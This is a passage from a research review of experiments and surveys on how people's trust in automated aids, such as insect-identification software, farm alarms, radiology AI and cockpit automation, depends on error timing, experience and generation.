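Nourani, King and Ragan (2020), in *The Role of Domain Expertise in User Trust*, varied when errors appeared in software that seemed to identify insects and other arthropods. Participants reviewed 40 photographs, each with a name and a highlighted region that supposedly explained it. Nineteen names were right and 21 were wrong. Some participants saw all the correctly named photographs first, and others saw all the wrongly named ones first. The analysis included 111 people, who were either novices (mostly computing students) or had at least a year of university coursework in entomology. Everyone rated their trust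 from 1 to 7 after every five photographs.

The order of the errors made no significant difference to the novices, who trusted the software either way and overestimated its accuracy. They often could not tell that a name was wrong, so they noticed few of the early failures. Among the experts, those who saw the errors first had lower average trust. Of these 27 people, 11 said they had never trusted the software, and only 8 said their trust had risen. One noticed that the software had improved but found its earlier mistakes "too scandalous" to forgive.

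Average trust overstates the evidence for primacy, however. Even an unbiased person who based each rating on the percentage of answers that had been correct so far would report higher average trust if the correct answers came first. That percentage would be 100 after 15 photographs and fall to 47.5 by the end. If the errors came first, it would be zero after 20 photographs and rise to the same 47.5. Averaged over the eight ratings, it would be about 80 percent with the correct answers first and 17 percent with the errors first.

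The final judgments are a fairer test, because by then everyone had seen the same 40 photographs. Experts who had seen the correct answers first still gave higher estimates of the software's accuracy, which points to a primacy effect. On a longer trust questionnaire at the end, the effect of order fell just short of statistical significance. Nourani and colleagues also found that trust fell much further among experts who began with correct answers than it rose among those who began with errors. If the experts had simply kept a running tally of correct answers and errors, the two changes would have been about the same size.

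Sanchez (2006) found the opposite in *Factors That Affect Trust and Reliance On An Automated Aid*. Participants drove a simulated farm vehicle for an hour, using the arrow keys to keep a drifting square inside its box. An automated system warned them of deer ahead. They could check the system by holding down the space bar to see the view outside, but the steering keys stopped working while they looked. Sanchez treated more checking as a sign of less reliance on the system.

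The system handled 95.4 percent of 240 events correctly. It made ten errors of one type, either false alarms or misses, and then one error of the other type near the end. Sixty younger and 60 older adults encountered the ten errors in the first half hour, in the second half hour, or spread across the whole session.

People who encountered the errors in the second half hour trusted the system least afterwards. Those who encountered them in the first half hour, followed by a nearly error-free second half hour, gave higher ratings, similar to those of people whose errors were spread out. This is evidence for a recency effect. Sanchez notes another possible explanation, that half an hour of perfect performance raised expectations and made the later errors more surprising.

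The insect experts probably responded differently partly because their early experience was worse. Sanchez's early-error group saw ten mistakes in about 120 events and then had 30 minutes for its impression to recover. The experts saw 21 wrong names in a row, enough to suggest that the software couldn't do the job, and then only 19 correct ones. Real automation rarely fails as badly as the insect software did, so Sanchez's error rate is more realistic.

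Trust and checking again changed at different times, but here trust recovered first. Older adults who encountered the errors early thought the system was highly reliable by the end, but they showed no clear tendency to stop checking its alarms during the last half hour. Younger adults did start to rely on it more. Older adults also gave higher trust ratings overall, except when the errors came late. These results don't separate the effects of age from those of the different technologies the two groups grew up with.

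### Experience teaches people which errors to expect

Participants who had met false alarms learned to check alarms and to stop looking when the system was silent. Those who had met misses learned to keep looking when the system was silent and to stop checking alarms. When the system then made one error of the opposite type, 123 of 140 participants failed to catch it. That is a detection rate of 12 percent, compared with 54 percent for the type of error they had come to expect. The 140 include 20 young farmers whom Sanchez tested separately.

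Operators who learned on a system that often gave false alarms may thus be skeptical in a way that no longer helps. They will question a warning, but they may be no more likely than a newcomer to notice when the replacement system fails to give one.

The farmers checked alarms more often than other young adults did, although their trust ratings were no lower. At least 70 percent of them kept verifying alarms even when every alarm so far had been correct and the system's only errors had been misses. Sanchez suggests that automation on real farm machinery seldom fails unless something has broken, so the farmers may have taken one error as a sign of lasting damage. They also knew how serious a collision can be, which may explain the checking. If the first explanation is right, experience with reliable equipment made them less forgiving, which is evidence against the idea that skepticism comes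 from bad early equipment.

Sanchez describes an earlier experiment by Riley, which found that pilots relied on faulty automation more than students did. Neither researcher could randomly assign people to occupations, so something other than occupation may have caused the differences.

The farmers' reaction resembles the first-failure effect, in which the first error after a long faultless period lowers trust and reliance more than later errors do. Sanchez found partial support for it. Participants whose system had been perfect for 30 minutes checked noticeably more after its first mistake, while the other groups showed no such jump. Many people in those groups had been checking from the first minute, so they had less confidence to lose. If the effect extends to working life, it is another reason to expect a rare failure to lower newcomers' trust more than veterans'.

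### Recovery within an hour and across a week

In a 1992 experiment by Lee and Moray, as Sanchez recounts it, people operated a simulated process with an automatic pump. Faults lowered trust, but it recovered promptly once the pump worked properly again. A fault after a period of reliable operation lowered trust considerably, while a fault that followed other faults lowered it only a little. During a long run of faults, trust began to rise before the pump had recovered, probably because people had got used to the faults.

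Recovery was slower and less complete when people used a system over several days. *Second Chance for a First Impression?* (Tolmeijer, Gadiraju and colleagues, 2021) followed 201 online participants through three sessions held two days apart. In each session, participants searched twice for a house that met a list of requirements. They could look through 12 houses themselves or ask an automated adviser, whose suggestion they could check by opening the details. The adviser was either always right or always wrong within a session. The study randomly assigned each person to one of the eight possible orders of good and bad sessions.

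People whose only good session came first had higher average trust than people whose only good session came last. As with the insect experts, a running tally would produce the same difference. A tally would also produce differences among people who had two good sessions in different orders, but Tolmeijer and colleagues found none. Trust also rose at each step among people who had a bad session followed by two good ones. First impressions had some effect, but two days of good advice did a lot to repair a bad one.

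In the last session, four groups had the same accurate adviser but different histories with it, so comparing them is close to a cohort comparison. The table shows how often people who looked at the adviser's suggestion accepted it.

| Order of sessions | Accepted in the last session's first search | Accepted in its second search |
|---|---:|---:|
| Good, good, good | 84% | 89% |
| Good, bad, good | 71% | 93% |
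| Bad, good, good | 53% | 72% |
| Bad, bad, good | 67% | 73% |

With the groups pooled, people who had started with a good session accepted the correct suggestion 79 percent of the time in the first search and 91 percent in the second. Those who had started with a bad session accepted it 59 and 73 percent of the time. The groups in the second and third rows had both been through one bad session, so comparing them is especially useful. The group that had the bad session first was more reluctant four days later than the group that had it only two days before, the opposite of a recency effect.

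These percentages come from only 14 to 19 people in each cell, so gaps of this size could easily be due to chance. They also leave out everyone who did not open the suggestion. The results suggest that early failures might affect reliance for several days, and a larger, inexpensive experiment could settle the matter.

The same data show little sign that early failures drove people away. Among those who had two bad sessions and then a good one, 71 percent consulted the adviser in their first search and 63 percent in their last. Use ended below half only in the group whose three sessions were all bad, where it was 29 percent. Manual searching was deliberately tedious and consulting the adviser took one click, so people may avoid automation more often where trying it again takes more effort or carries more risk.

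A description can also create a lasting first impression. Barg-Walkow and Rogers (2016) told people that an aid was 60, 75 or 90 percent reliable, when it was always 75 percent reliable. They ran one experiment over two days and another over four. People who had heard the inflated figure judged the aid accurately after the first day, but those who had heard the low figure kept underestimating it to the end. This fits the idea that recruits can pick up doubts from colleagues. The groups differed little in how much they used the aid, which makes this another case in which opinions differed more than behavior.

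### How far these results reach

The longest of these experiments lasted about a week, and most took an hour or less. Short experiments can exaggerate the effect of early failures. The block in which the Dalhousie aid was no better than guessing made up a sixth of a participant's experience with it, whereas two bad years are a fifteenth of a 30-year career. Short experiments can also miss habits that take months to form, such as always confirming a result by hand.

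Most participants were students or online workers with little to lose. Those in the house-hunting study earned an extra 25 pence for each correct answer. A failure that injures someone could affect trust much more, given that outcomes mattered even in Yang and colleagues' picture-recognition task. The insect study gives another reason to expect stronger effects among professionals, because the timing of errors affected only participants who could recognize them.

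None of these experiments replaced the failing aid with a new one. Participants saw the same aid get better or worse, and nobody told them that engineers had repaired it. The nearest equivalent was the warning in the first Dalhousie experiment that accuracy might vary between sites. A radiologist whose hospital buys a different program has a much better reason to disregard the old one's mistakes, but these experiments don't show whether she would.

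## Experiments comparing junior with senior and younger with older operators

Researchers can give a trainee radiologist and one with twenty years' experience the same scans and software, and decide in advance which of the software's answers will be wrong. Such experiments test professionals, whom most laboratory studies of changing reliability leave out. But researchers cannot randomly assign seniority. Senior staff differ from junior staff in age, skill and confidence as well as in the automation they learned on, so a difference in how the two groups calibrate trust may be consistent with a cohort effect but cannot establish one.

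If an experiment reports only how operators respond when the software is wrong, a difference between groups could reflect either general distrust of automation or skill at the job. Operators who distrust automation in general should reject more of its advice, whether it is right or wrong, while more skilled operators should mainly reject wrong advice, because they can see the answer for themselves.

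### Wrong suggestions in radiology

Radiologists use a standard scale called BI-RADS to grade how suspicious a mammogram looks. Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, asked 27 radiologists to grade 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was an AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong.

| Radiologists | Correct grades when the suggestion was right | Correct grades when it was wrong |
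|---|---:|---:|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

When the suggestion was wrong, the very experienced radiologists were right more than twice as often as the inexperienced ones, but they still got most of these mammograms wrong. The moderately experienced radiologists did only slightly better than the inexperienced ones. The inexperienced radiologists were also especially likely to follow a suggestion that overstated how suspicious a mammogram was.

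When the suggestions were right, the three groups' results were within three percentage points of each other. General distrust alone would not produce this result, because a group that discounted all advice would also lose some of the benefit of good advice. But the very experienced group may have discounted the advice and made up the loss through their own skill.

The experiment probably overstates how often radiologists make errors in practice. In *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, Sánchez (2026) points out that 12 errors in 40 cases is far above the error rate of systems in clinical use, and that no patient's care depended on the answers.

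A smaller mammography experiment in Milan found a similar but weaker trend. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* (2026) reports that Filippo Pesapane and colleagues tested six breast radiologists, two at each of three levels of experience, and altered 30 percent of the AI's suggestions by one category. When radiologists saw the suggestion before forming a view, the least experienced pair showed automation bias in 41.7 percent of the altered cases and the most experienced pair in 30.0 percent. The totals imply about 36.7 percent for the middle pair.

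Those rates correspond to 25, 22 and 18 biased answers out of 60. A difference of seven answers between two pairs of people could easily come from who happened to take part.

The Milan radiologists also read the mammograms with heatmaps showing which parts of the image most influenced the software. The rate of automation bias fell to one in five in the least experienced pair and about one in six in the most experienced. Most of the gap between the pairs disappeared, which suggests that the juniors had followed bad advice partly because they had little else to judge it by. However, the radiologists always saw the heatmaps in the third round of readings, so familiarity with the images may have contributed.

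### False alarms on brain scans

Experience made a larger difference when software wrongly reported aneurysms (weak bulges in an artery). In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms*, Kim, Schramm and colleagues (2025) had nine radiologists read 20 brain scans twice, at least four weeks apart, once with commercial AI software and once without. The software raised at least one false alarm on ten of the scans. Three readers were trainees with a year or less in brain imaging, three were qualified radiologists and three were qualified specialists in brain imaging.

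Trainees rated 19 of the 30 falsely marked places as certainly free of an aneurysm when reading without the software, but only 7 when reading with it. The number fell from 18 to 14 among the general radiologists and stayed at 19 among the specialists. With the software, trainees also recommended follow-up MRI scans for 21 of the falsely marked places, compared with 9 without it.

The trainees still had good reason to value the software. They found 69 percent of the aneurysms on their own and all of them with its help. The specialists had little to gain because they found 94 percent unaided. A trainee who takes every mark seriously may therefore be relying on the software sensibly, even though she will sometimes order an unnecessary scan.

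The specialists did not clearly have long experience with bad software either. They had worked in radiology for 8, 9 and 18 years, so they had entered the field up to about a decade apart, and Kim and colleagues did not report what software they had used before. Their resistance to false alarms is equally consistent with a cohort effect and with knowing what a normal artery looks like.

Two of the radiologists said they would feel compelled to follow up the software's findings for legal reasons, even if they doubted that there was an aneurysm. In hospital records, a follow-up ordered for this reason would look like trust in the software.

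### Students and qualified radiographers

Rainey, Bond and colleagues (2025), in *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, compared 54 students with 40 qualified radiographers, the professionals who take X-rays. Each participant received three examinations of an arm or hand, drawn at random from a set of 21. They first looked for a fracture or other abnormality on their own, then saw a heatmap, and finally the AI's verdict and confidence level. The researchers deliberately used a poor system, which was right on only 12 of the 21 examinations.

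| Group | AI's verdict | Accuracy before AI | Accuracy after its verdict | Change in points |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Students | Right | 44.3% | 57.3% | +13.0 |
| Students | Wrong | 59.0% | 49.4% | −9.6 |
| Radiographers | Right | 50.5% | 65.2% | +14.7 |
| Radiographers | Wrong | 68.6% | 64.3% | −4.3 |

The radiographers lost less than the students from wrong verdicts and gained slightly more from right ones. General skepticism of the AI should have reduced their gain from right verdicts, so the pattern looks more like an ability to tell good advice from bad. The evidence is limited, however. Only 53 student answers and 39 radiographer answers followed a wrong verdict, and the overall difference in accuracy between the groups was not statistically significant. Participants also used whatever device they had, and many looked at the X-rays on a phone.

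Qualified radiographers trusted the AI slightly less than students did. Before seeing any examinations, they rated their trust at an average of 3.9 on a scale from 0 to 5, while students averaged 4.1. By the end, contact with a poor system had lowered both averages by 0.7. Radiographers also reported changing their minds less often after the AI's verdict, in 19.3 percent of responses compared with 32.7 percent for students.

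Rainey and colleagues suggest a generational explanation. They assume the students were younger on average, and note that Generation Z, born between the mid-1990s and the mid-2010s, is more likely to trust technology. They also describe this generation as more likely to recognise technology's pitfalls, which would make the students' larger losses harder to explain. They did not test either idea by comparing people of different ages with the same training. Age, qualification and clinical experience varied together, so the results cannot show which of them mattered.

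### When the software stays silent

In all these radiology experiments, readers received visible advice that they could accept or reject. When software misses an abnormality, the reader has no such advice to examine. Kim and colleagues did not test misses, but they found that many of their readers assumed the software would catch nearly every aneurysm and worried little about what it might overlook. Reading times also fell at every level of experience when readers used the software. The specialists were not swayed by its false alarms, but they still read faster with it, averaging 118 seconds per scan compared with 154 without it, a reduction of 23 percent.

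In a British experiment, experienced mammogram readers were much more vulnerable to an AI's misses than to its false alarms. Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026), in *Automation bias in action*, recruited ten readers from the National Health Service's breast screening programme, with a median of 14 years' experience. The readers graded 60 cases alone and then, six weeks later, with commercial AI. The AI had missed the cancer in 14 cases and marked something in 14 healthy ones.

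On the 14 cancers the AI had missed, the readers' median sensitivity (the share of cancers they caught) fell from 71 percent without the AI to 39 percent with it. A typical reader found about ten of these cancers alone and five or six with the AI. Readers also made slightly fewer eye fixations per second on these cases when they had the AI, 0.44 compared with 0.47, which fits the idea that they searched less when the software had marked nothing.

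False alarms had the opposite effect. Readers correctly cleared 21 percent of these healthy cases without the AI and 39 percent with its misleading marks. One reason may be that the software displayed a suspicion score next to each mark, and low scores reassured readers. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes a normal mammogram on which the software made three marks, with scores of only 35, 35 and 10 out of 100. Six of the ten readers wrongly marked something suspicious on their own, but only two did so with the AI.

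The order of the rounds could also explain both results. The AI round always came second, and readers who had become less willing to recall patients by then would have missed more cancers and cleared more healthy women, whatever the software did. Sensitivity fell so much that this is probably not the whole explanation, but having half the readers start with the AI would have helped to rule it out.

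Rejecting false alarms while accepting the absence of a mark resembles the farm-vehicle result, in which people who had learned to expect false alarms seldom caught a miss. Radiologists who began with early mammography software, which often marked healthy tissue, might also have learned to expect false alarms. But skilled readers without that history would show much the same pattern, since they can judge a mark by looking at one spot but must search the whole image to find what the software missed. The British experiment had no group of trainees, so it cannot show whether long experience made readers more or less vulnerable to misses.

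### Where experience made no difference

Years of experience did not predict who benefited from AI when 140 radiologists assessed chest X-rays. They estimated the probability of 15 findings, such as an enlarged heart or fluid around the lungs, with and without an AI system's predictions. The AI made some radiologists more accurate and others less. Among the 136 who gave details of their background, the benefit did not differ significantly between those with more than the median six years' experience and those with less. Neither specialising in chest imaging nor having used AI tools before made a significant difference.

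The chest X-ray data also show how smaller studies could overestimate the benefit of AI for weaker radiologists. A radiologist who happens to do badly on a set of scans will probably do better on a second reading of the same scans, even if the AI adds nothing. Weaker radiologists seemed to gain more when the researchers measured unaided skill and the benefit of AI on the same scans, but the relationship was no longer statistically significant when they used separate scans for the two measurements.

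These results do not directly contradict the mammography experiments, because they concern the overall benefit of AI. Suppose one radiologist ignores the AI entirely, while another always follows it and gains as much from its correct predictions as she loses from its errors. Both get zero benefit, despite relying on it very differently. A split at six years also groups a radiologist in her seventh year with one about to retire, so any effect of very early software would be hard to see.

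Rezazade Mehrizi, Mol and colleagues (2023), in *The impact of AI suggestions on radiologists' decisions*, came closer to testing the effect of formative experience. A senior radiologist they worked with had noted that many radiologists had bad experiences with computer-aided detection, the forerunner of today's AI, and might distrust its successors, so they asked their 92 participants about previous use of such tools. Each participant graded both breasts in 15 mammogram examinations, with AI suggestions that were wrong for 8 of the 30 breasts.

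Participants graded 78 percent of breasts correctly when the suggestion was right and 28 percent when it was wrong. Previous experience with detection software or AI made no significant difference to their errors. The average error was 0.05 points on the grading scale for people with little such experience and 0.06 for people with more.

Those averages are a poor test of skepticism, however, because grades that are too high count as positive errors and grades that are too low count as negative ones, so they cancel. The researchers made four of the eight wrong suggestions too high and four too low, so a radiologist who followed every suggestion would have had an average error of about zero, the same as one who graded every breast correctly. The two groups' errors were also about equally spread out, which is slightly better evidence that they performed alike.

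The comparison has other weaknesses as a test of a cohort effect. Seventy-one percent of participants had never used such tools, which left about 27 who had. Asking whether people have used detection software also doesn't show whether it worked badly or when in their careers they first used it. The study found no difference by experience of reading mammograms either, but it measured experience by how often and how recently participants had read them, and more than half read fewer than ten a week.

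Some participants first watched a brief video about the pitfalls of medical AI, intended to change their attitudes. Their errors did not differ significantly from those of participants who watched a favourable video or no video. People may need to experience failures to become more careful, or a warning may make them doubt the advice without helping them see which parts are wrong.

### Pilots and a fire that was not there

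In *Automation Bias* (1998), Mosier, Skitka and colleagues had 25 professional pilots fly a simulated computerised cockpit in which some automated functions failed. The pilots could have caught these failures by checking other displays, but those with more flight experience were no better at catching them.

At one point an automated message reported an engine fire that the other instruments did not confirm. Pilots shut the engine down anyway, and many later remembered confirming signs that had never appeared. Such memories could interfere with learning, because a pilot who believes that several instruments agreed will not count the event as an automation failure and so has no reason to trust the automation less.

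The most experienced pilots of the 1990s had mostly started on aircraft with far less automation. If learning to fly that way had produced lasting vigilance, they should have caught more of the failures. This counts somewhat against a cohort effect, but starting with little automation is different from starting with unreliable automation. Over their long careers, these pilots may also have spent many uneventful hours in computerised cockpits, which would have encouraged them to check less.

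Mosier and colleagues also told some of the pilots that they would have to account for their performance, but this had no significant effect. Pilots who said they felt accountable checked the automation more and made fewer errors, but the researchers had not assigned that feeling at random, and careful pilots may be more inclined to report it. According to the Radiological Society of North America (RSNA), Dratsch has suggested that automation bias might decrease if users feel accountable for their own decisions. The pilots' results make it doubtful that just telling users they are accountable would be enough.

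Airliners normally have two pilots. In *Aircrews and automation bias* (2001), Mosier and colleagues found that the bias persisted in professional two-pilot crews, as did the false memories of the engine fire. Pairing a veteran with a newcomer may therefore improve safety less than one would hope, although the experiment was not designed to compare pairs with different histories.

### Younger and older people on the road

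Experiments in road traffic contradict the simple view that older people are more skeptical of automation. In a driving simulator, younger adults lost more trust than older adults did after the automation failed. In another experiment, older pedestrians placed more trust than younger ones in the signals that automated vehicles give pedestrians. The older adults in the farm-vehicle experiment also gave higher trust ratings in most conditions, although they were slower to stop checking the alarms.

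These comparisons have an advantage over the radiology experiments because automated vehicles are new to nearly everyone, so the older participants did not have decades more practice with them. The differences are therefore more likely to come from age, or from the other technology people grew up with, than from long experience with this kind of automation.

If ageing does raise trust, it could hide a cohort effect. In the hypothetical survey of operators who started work in 1991 and 2021, the older group's average trust was 0.5 points lower for each additional year of age. If ageing raises trust by 0.2 points a year, entry year would have to account for 0.7 points a year, which is more than the observed gap. Even if a survey finds no gap, early experience might have lowered veterans' trust by as much as ageing raised it.

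Simulator results do not show that older professionals are generally more trusting. Older people who volunteer for research on automated driving may be unusually keen on technology, and a simulated failure hurts nobody. A smaller loss of trust also does not show better judgment, because an older driver may have reasonably treated one failure as an exception or may not have noticed how serious it was.

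### Separating skill from skepticism

Senior operators might resist wrong advice because they distrust automation or because they already know the answer. Dratsch and colleagues' results cannot distinguish between these explanations because, as the researchers acknowledged, according to Diagnostic Imaging, they did not compare the radiologists' performance with and without AI. Two simple models show how much the interpretation of the results depends on this comparison.

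In the first model, a radiologist accepts a suggestion without thinking on a fixed share *r* of mammograms. On the rest she uses her own judgment, which is right with probability *s*. Her accuracy is then:

with right suggestions: *r* + (1 − *r*) × *s*

with wrong suggestions: (1 − *r*) × *s*

Subtracting the second line from the first leaves *r*, so the gap between the two accuracies is the rate at which she follows advice blindly. That rate is about 60 percent (79.7 − 19.8) for the inexperienced group and 37 percent for the very experienced group.

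In the second model, the radiologist recognises the correct grade on a share *k* of mammograms and then ignores the suggestion. When she doesn't recognise it, she follows the suggestion with probability *f* and otherwise gets the grade wrong:

with right suggestions: *k* + (1 − *k*) × *f*

with wrong suggestions: *k*

The inexperienced group's *k* is then 19.8 percent, and its *f* is about 75 percent. Both models reproduce all six accuracies that Dratsch and colleagues reported.

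| Radiologists | Model 1: advice followed blindly | Model 1: accuracy without AI | Model 2: advice followed when stuck | Model 2: accuracy without AI |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Inexperienced | 60% | 49% | 75% | 20% |
| Moderately experienced | 57% | 57% | 75% | 25% |
| Very experienced | 37% | 72% | 68% | 46% |

In the first model, experienced radiologists are more skilled and also much less inclined to follow advice. In the second, all three groups are about equally likely to follow advice when they don't know the answer, and nearly all the difference comes from skill. The models predict very different accuracies without AI, so a round of unaided readings would have helped to decide between them. Real radiologists would sometimes guess correctly, which would raise the second model's figures. Both models also assume that the mammograms with wrong suggestions were no harder than the others.

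The aneurysm experiment did include unaided readings. Without the software, trainees and specialists dismissed the same number of the falsely marked places, 19 of 30, but only the trainees changed their ratings much once the software had marked them. This could reflect a real difference in reliance, but the two groups may also have given the same ratings for different reasons. A specialist might recognise a harmless loop in an artery, while a trainee who misses almost a third of real aneurysms might not have noticed anything there. The mark would then draw the trainee's attention to something the specialist had already considered.

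In *Artificial Intelligence‐assisted Endoscopy and Examiner Confidence*, Roser, Meinikheim and colleagues (2025) analysed decisions by 22 endoscopists who judged videos with and without AI in an experiment on Barrett's oesophagus, a change in the lining of the gullet that can lead to cancer. A few of the endoscopists were experts in the condition. The paper's counts allow a closer comparison because the decisions can be grouped by whether the endoscopist had been right before seeing the AI's answer.

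| First answer and AI's answer | What the endoscopist then did | Non-experts | Experts |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| First answer right, AI wrong | Switched to the wrong answer | 15 of 52 (29%) | 5 of 18 (28%) |
| First answer wrong, AI right | Switched to the right answer | 70 of 183 (38%) | 16 of 57 (28%) |
| Both right | Switched to the wrong answer | 6 of 457 (1%) | 5 of 183 (3%) |

Experts switched from a correct answer to the AI's wrong one about as often as non-experts did. Without AI, experts were only slightly more accurate, at 71 percent compared with 68. These results fit the idea that seniors resist wrong advice better mainly when they are much more skilled, but 18 decisions are far too few to establish it.

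The second row gives some evidence that experts were more skeptical, since they accepted fewer useful corrections. Roser and colleagues found that, after correct advice, experts changed their judgments for the worse significantly more often than non-experts did, and suggest that experts may be averse to algorithms. The finding depends on only five such changes by experts. In all five, the endoscopist had at first agreed with the software, and some may simply have changed their minds after watching the video again. The questionnaires showed no sign of distrust. Experts rated the system as easier to use than non-experts did, and the two groups' survey answers about their experience with it did not differ significantly.

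Experts were also more confident than non-experts, whether or not they were right. High confidence in their own judgment would make people less likely to accept anyone's advice, and that confidence may be unrelated to bad software. Sánchez describes an experiment that shows how to check for this. Researchers gave physicians the same incorrect advice but attributed it to either an AI system or a human expert. The advice reduced accuracy by a similar amount in both cases.

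A better experiment would combine these methods. Junior and senior operators would first answer every case alone and state how sure they were. They would then receive advice that was sometimes wrong, with both misses and false alarms. Researchers would attribute half the advice to software and half to a colleague, and would compare juniors and seniors only on cases where both had given the same first answer with the same confidence. Researchers would also need to ask for reasons, or track eye movements, to identify trainees who had the right answer only because they had overlooked something.

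| Why seniors resist wrong advice | Seniors' acceptance of right advice, compared with matched juniors | Seniors' acceptance of the same advice from a colleague |
|---|---|---|
| They know the answer | About the same | About the same |
| They are reluctant to take advice from anyone | Lower | Lower |
| They distrust automation | Lower | About the same |

Even the last result would not show whether the distrust came from early failures, a recent one, or age. To find out, researchers could test senior operators from workplaces that replaced unreliable software at different times, like the two hospitals in the earlier example. If those who had spent longer with the unreliable software accepted correct advice from a new system less often than the others did, but took a colleague's advice just as readily, formative experience would be the most likely explanation.

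## Surveys of pilots, clinicians and software developers

Surveys can reach hundreds of professionals, while experiments usually test a few dozen. In *Pilot Perception Of Automation Use*, Leadens (2020) surveyed 121 US pilots, and their answers suggest that younger airline pilots trust automated aircraft systems more than older ones do. A cohort effect would produce that result, but so could differences in age, rank, flying hours or aircraft.

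### Two generations of airline pilots

Leadens recruited the pilots in December 2019 through an online forum and a Facebook group. Sixty-seven of the 121 pilots were Millennials or Generation Z, all 38 or younger, and the other 54 were Generation X or baby boomers. They rated three statements meant to measure trust, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The younger group averaged 3.42 and the older group 2.97.

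The statistical test treated the 363 answers as if they came from 363 different people. One person's answers tend to resemble each other, so the test overstated the certainty of the result. In the worst case, every pilot gave the same answer three times, leaving only 121 independent observations. The test statistic then falls from 4.04 to 4.04/√3, or about 2.33. If the generations did not differ, a gap that large would turn up only about 2 percent of the time, so the main finding still holds. Leadens also reported generational differences in pilots' confidence with various levels of automation and in how far they saw managing automation as a core skill. Those results are weaker and use five answers per pilot, so they might not hold after the same correction.

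It is less clear that the three statements measure trust. One is about pilots' knowledge, specifically whether they immediately understand why the automation has failed or switched to a different mode (the task it is performing, such as holding an altitude). Leadens reports agreement of 78.1 percent in the younger group and 47.4 percent in the older one, but these percentages don't correspond to whole numbers of pilots in groups of 67 and 54, so they may leave out neutral answers. Another statement was that most surprises come from the pilot's own entries rather than from the system.

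The remaining statement, that onboard alerts will catch the pilot's entry errors, comes closest to measuring trust. Of the older pilots, 61.1 percent disagreed, compared with 38.8 percent of the younger ones. With one answer per pilot, chance would produce a gap of that size between 1 and 2 percent of the time. The older pilots may have been right, because a pilot who enters a valid but mistaken altitude may get no warning. But nobody can say which group was better calibrated without knowing how many errors the alerts catch on each aircraft.

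The generations also differed in flight experience and rank. Millennials averaged 4,019 flight hours, Generation X 9,694 and baby boomers 23,007. Thirteen of the 15 baby boomers were captains, compared with 22 of the 64 Millennials. The pilots flew various aircraft for various airlines, and Leadens recommends that a future study recruit from one airline and similar fleets. Leadens also notes that older generations typically learned on aircraft with little technology, which is different from learning on automation that often failed.

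### Hours in automated aircraft and hours overall

Hutchins, Holder and Hayward (1999), in *Pilot Attitudes Toward Automation*, had already removed the difference in equipment by surveying only pilots in one large US airline's Boeing 757/767 fleet, where the two models have nearly identical cockpits. The researchers sent out 2,909 questionnaires in 1998 and got 562 usable ones back. Respondents averaged 11,833 flight hours, 3,013 of them in automated aircraft.

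Total experience and experience with automation were partly separate in this group. Captains had 62 percent more total hours than first officers, but only 16 percent more hours in automated aircraft. The table shows how each kind of experience related to pilots' ratings of some of the 16 statements.

| Statement | Pilots with more automated hours | Pilots with more total hours |
|---|---|---|
| I always know which mode the autopilot is in | Agreed more | No link reported |
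| The automation still does things that surprise me | Agreed less | No link reported |
| I sometimes feel more like a button pusher than a pilot | Agreed less | No link reported |
| Automation does not reduce total workload | Agreed less | Agreed more |
| It is easier to fly through an assigned altitude in an automated aircraft | Agreed less | Agreed more |
| Training for this aircraft was as adequate as any I have had | No link reported | Agreed less |

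Hutchins and colleagues also extracted a general measure of discomfort with automation from all the answers. Pilots with more hours of flying with automation showed less discomfort, but total flying hours were not significantly related to it. The researchers inferred that pilots form their attitudes while using automation, and that their earlier flying may matter little.

Total hours are a rough stand-in for entry year, and the pilots with the most hours were not the least comfortable. They should have been if learning to fly in older aircraft had left a lasting general distrust. This is evidence against a large cohort effect, although pilots growing more comfortable with age could have hidden one. The veterans' worries were more specific. Hutchins and colleagues suggest that the habits pilots use to avoid overshooting an altitude in a conventional cockpit may not work in an automated one,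 and that senior pilots remembered when training covered every aircraft system in detail. Early experience may therefore leave people with particular habits and standards without making them generally skeptical.

The link between automated hours and comfort may not mean that practice increases comfort, because pilots who disliked the automation may have moved to other aircraft, leaving the contented ones to build up hours. If practice does increase comfort, however, Leadens' result is harder to dismiss. The older pilots in that survey had flown far more, and the baby boomers averaged 5,219 hours in their current aircraft alone. That practice should have raised their scores, so the gap between generations might have been even wider among pilots with equal practice.

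Military training gives pilots a very different start from civilian flying schools, so comparing the two is another test of formative experience. In the 1998 survey, 387 pilots had trained in the air force, navy or marines and 159 had no military training. The two groups gave similar answers. On individual statements, the only significant difference between any two backgrounds was that former air force pilots agreed more than former marines that automation helps them stay ahead of the aircraft. Hutchins and colleagues suggest that airline training and experience may erase the effects of earlier training. They did not ask what automation the military aircraft had or how well it worked, so this is only indirect evidence about early failures.

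### Beliefs that pilots share

Fifteen of the 16 statements came from a survey that Earl Wiener, a human factors researcher, carried out for NASA and published in 1989. Wiener's pilots worked for a different airline, and most were flying their first automated aircraft. Their median experience in the aircraft was 1,100 hours, compared with 2,570 in the later survey. Yet the two sets of answers matched closely. The later pilots were slightly more positive overall, although more of them felt like button pushers and complained about the time spent setting up the automation.

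This stability is puzzling because, within the 1998 survey, pilots with more hours in automated aircraft were more comfortable. Yet a group with more than twice the hours of Wiener's pilots gave nearly the same answers as they had.

*Rethinking Pilot Attitudes toward Automation*, an undated draft that follows up the 1999 study, proposes that pilots draw on shared beliefs about automation when they answer questionnaires. Its main evidence comes from interviews at another airline with pilots who were about to start flying the Airbus A320. Some had flown automated aircraft, and others had flown only older types, such as the DC-8. Both groups worried that the aircraft would do everything, leaving pilots to watch while their flying skills eroded. The pilots who had never used such automation could not have developed these concerns by experiencing its failures.

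The researchers then tried to predict the earlier survey's results from the interviews. Where pilots' shared beliefs all supported the same answer, they expected responses to cluster around a single peak. Where the beliefs conflicted, they generally expected two peaks, one for agreement and one for disagreement. They count nine of ten predictions as correct, but they had already seen the survey results, and predicting two peaks every time would have been right in six of the ten cases.

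The results may match those of Wiener's survey simply because the automation surprised both groups in the same ways. Wiener's questionnaire referred to the Boeing 757 by name, so both groups were judging much the same automation. The interviews are better evidence for shared beliefs than this match is.

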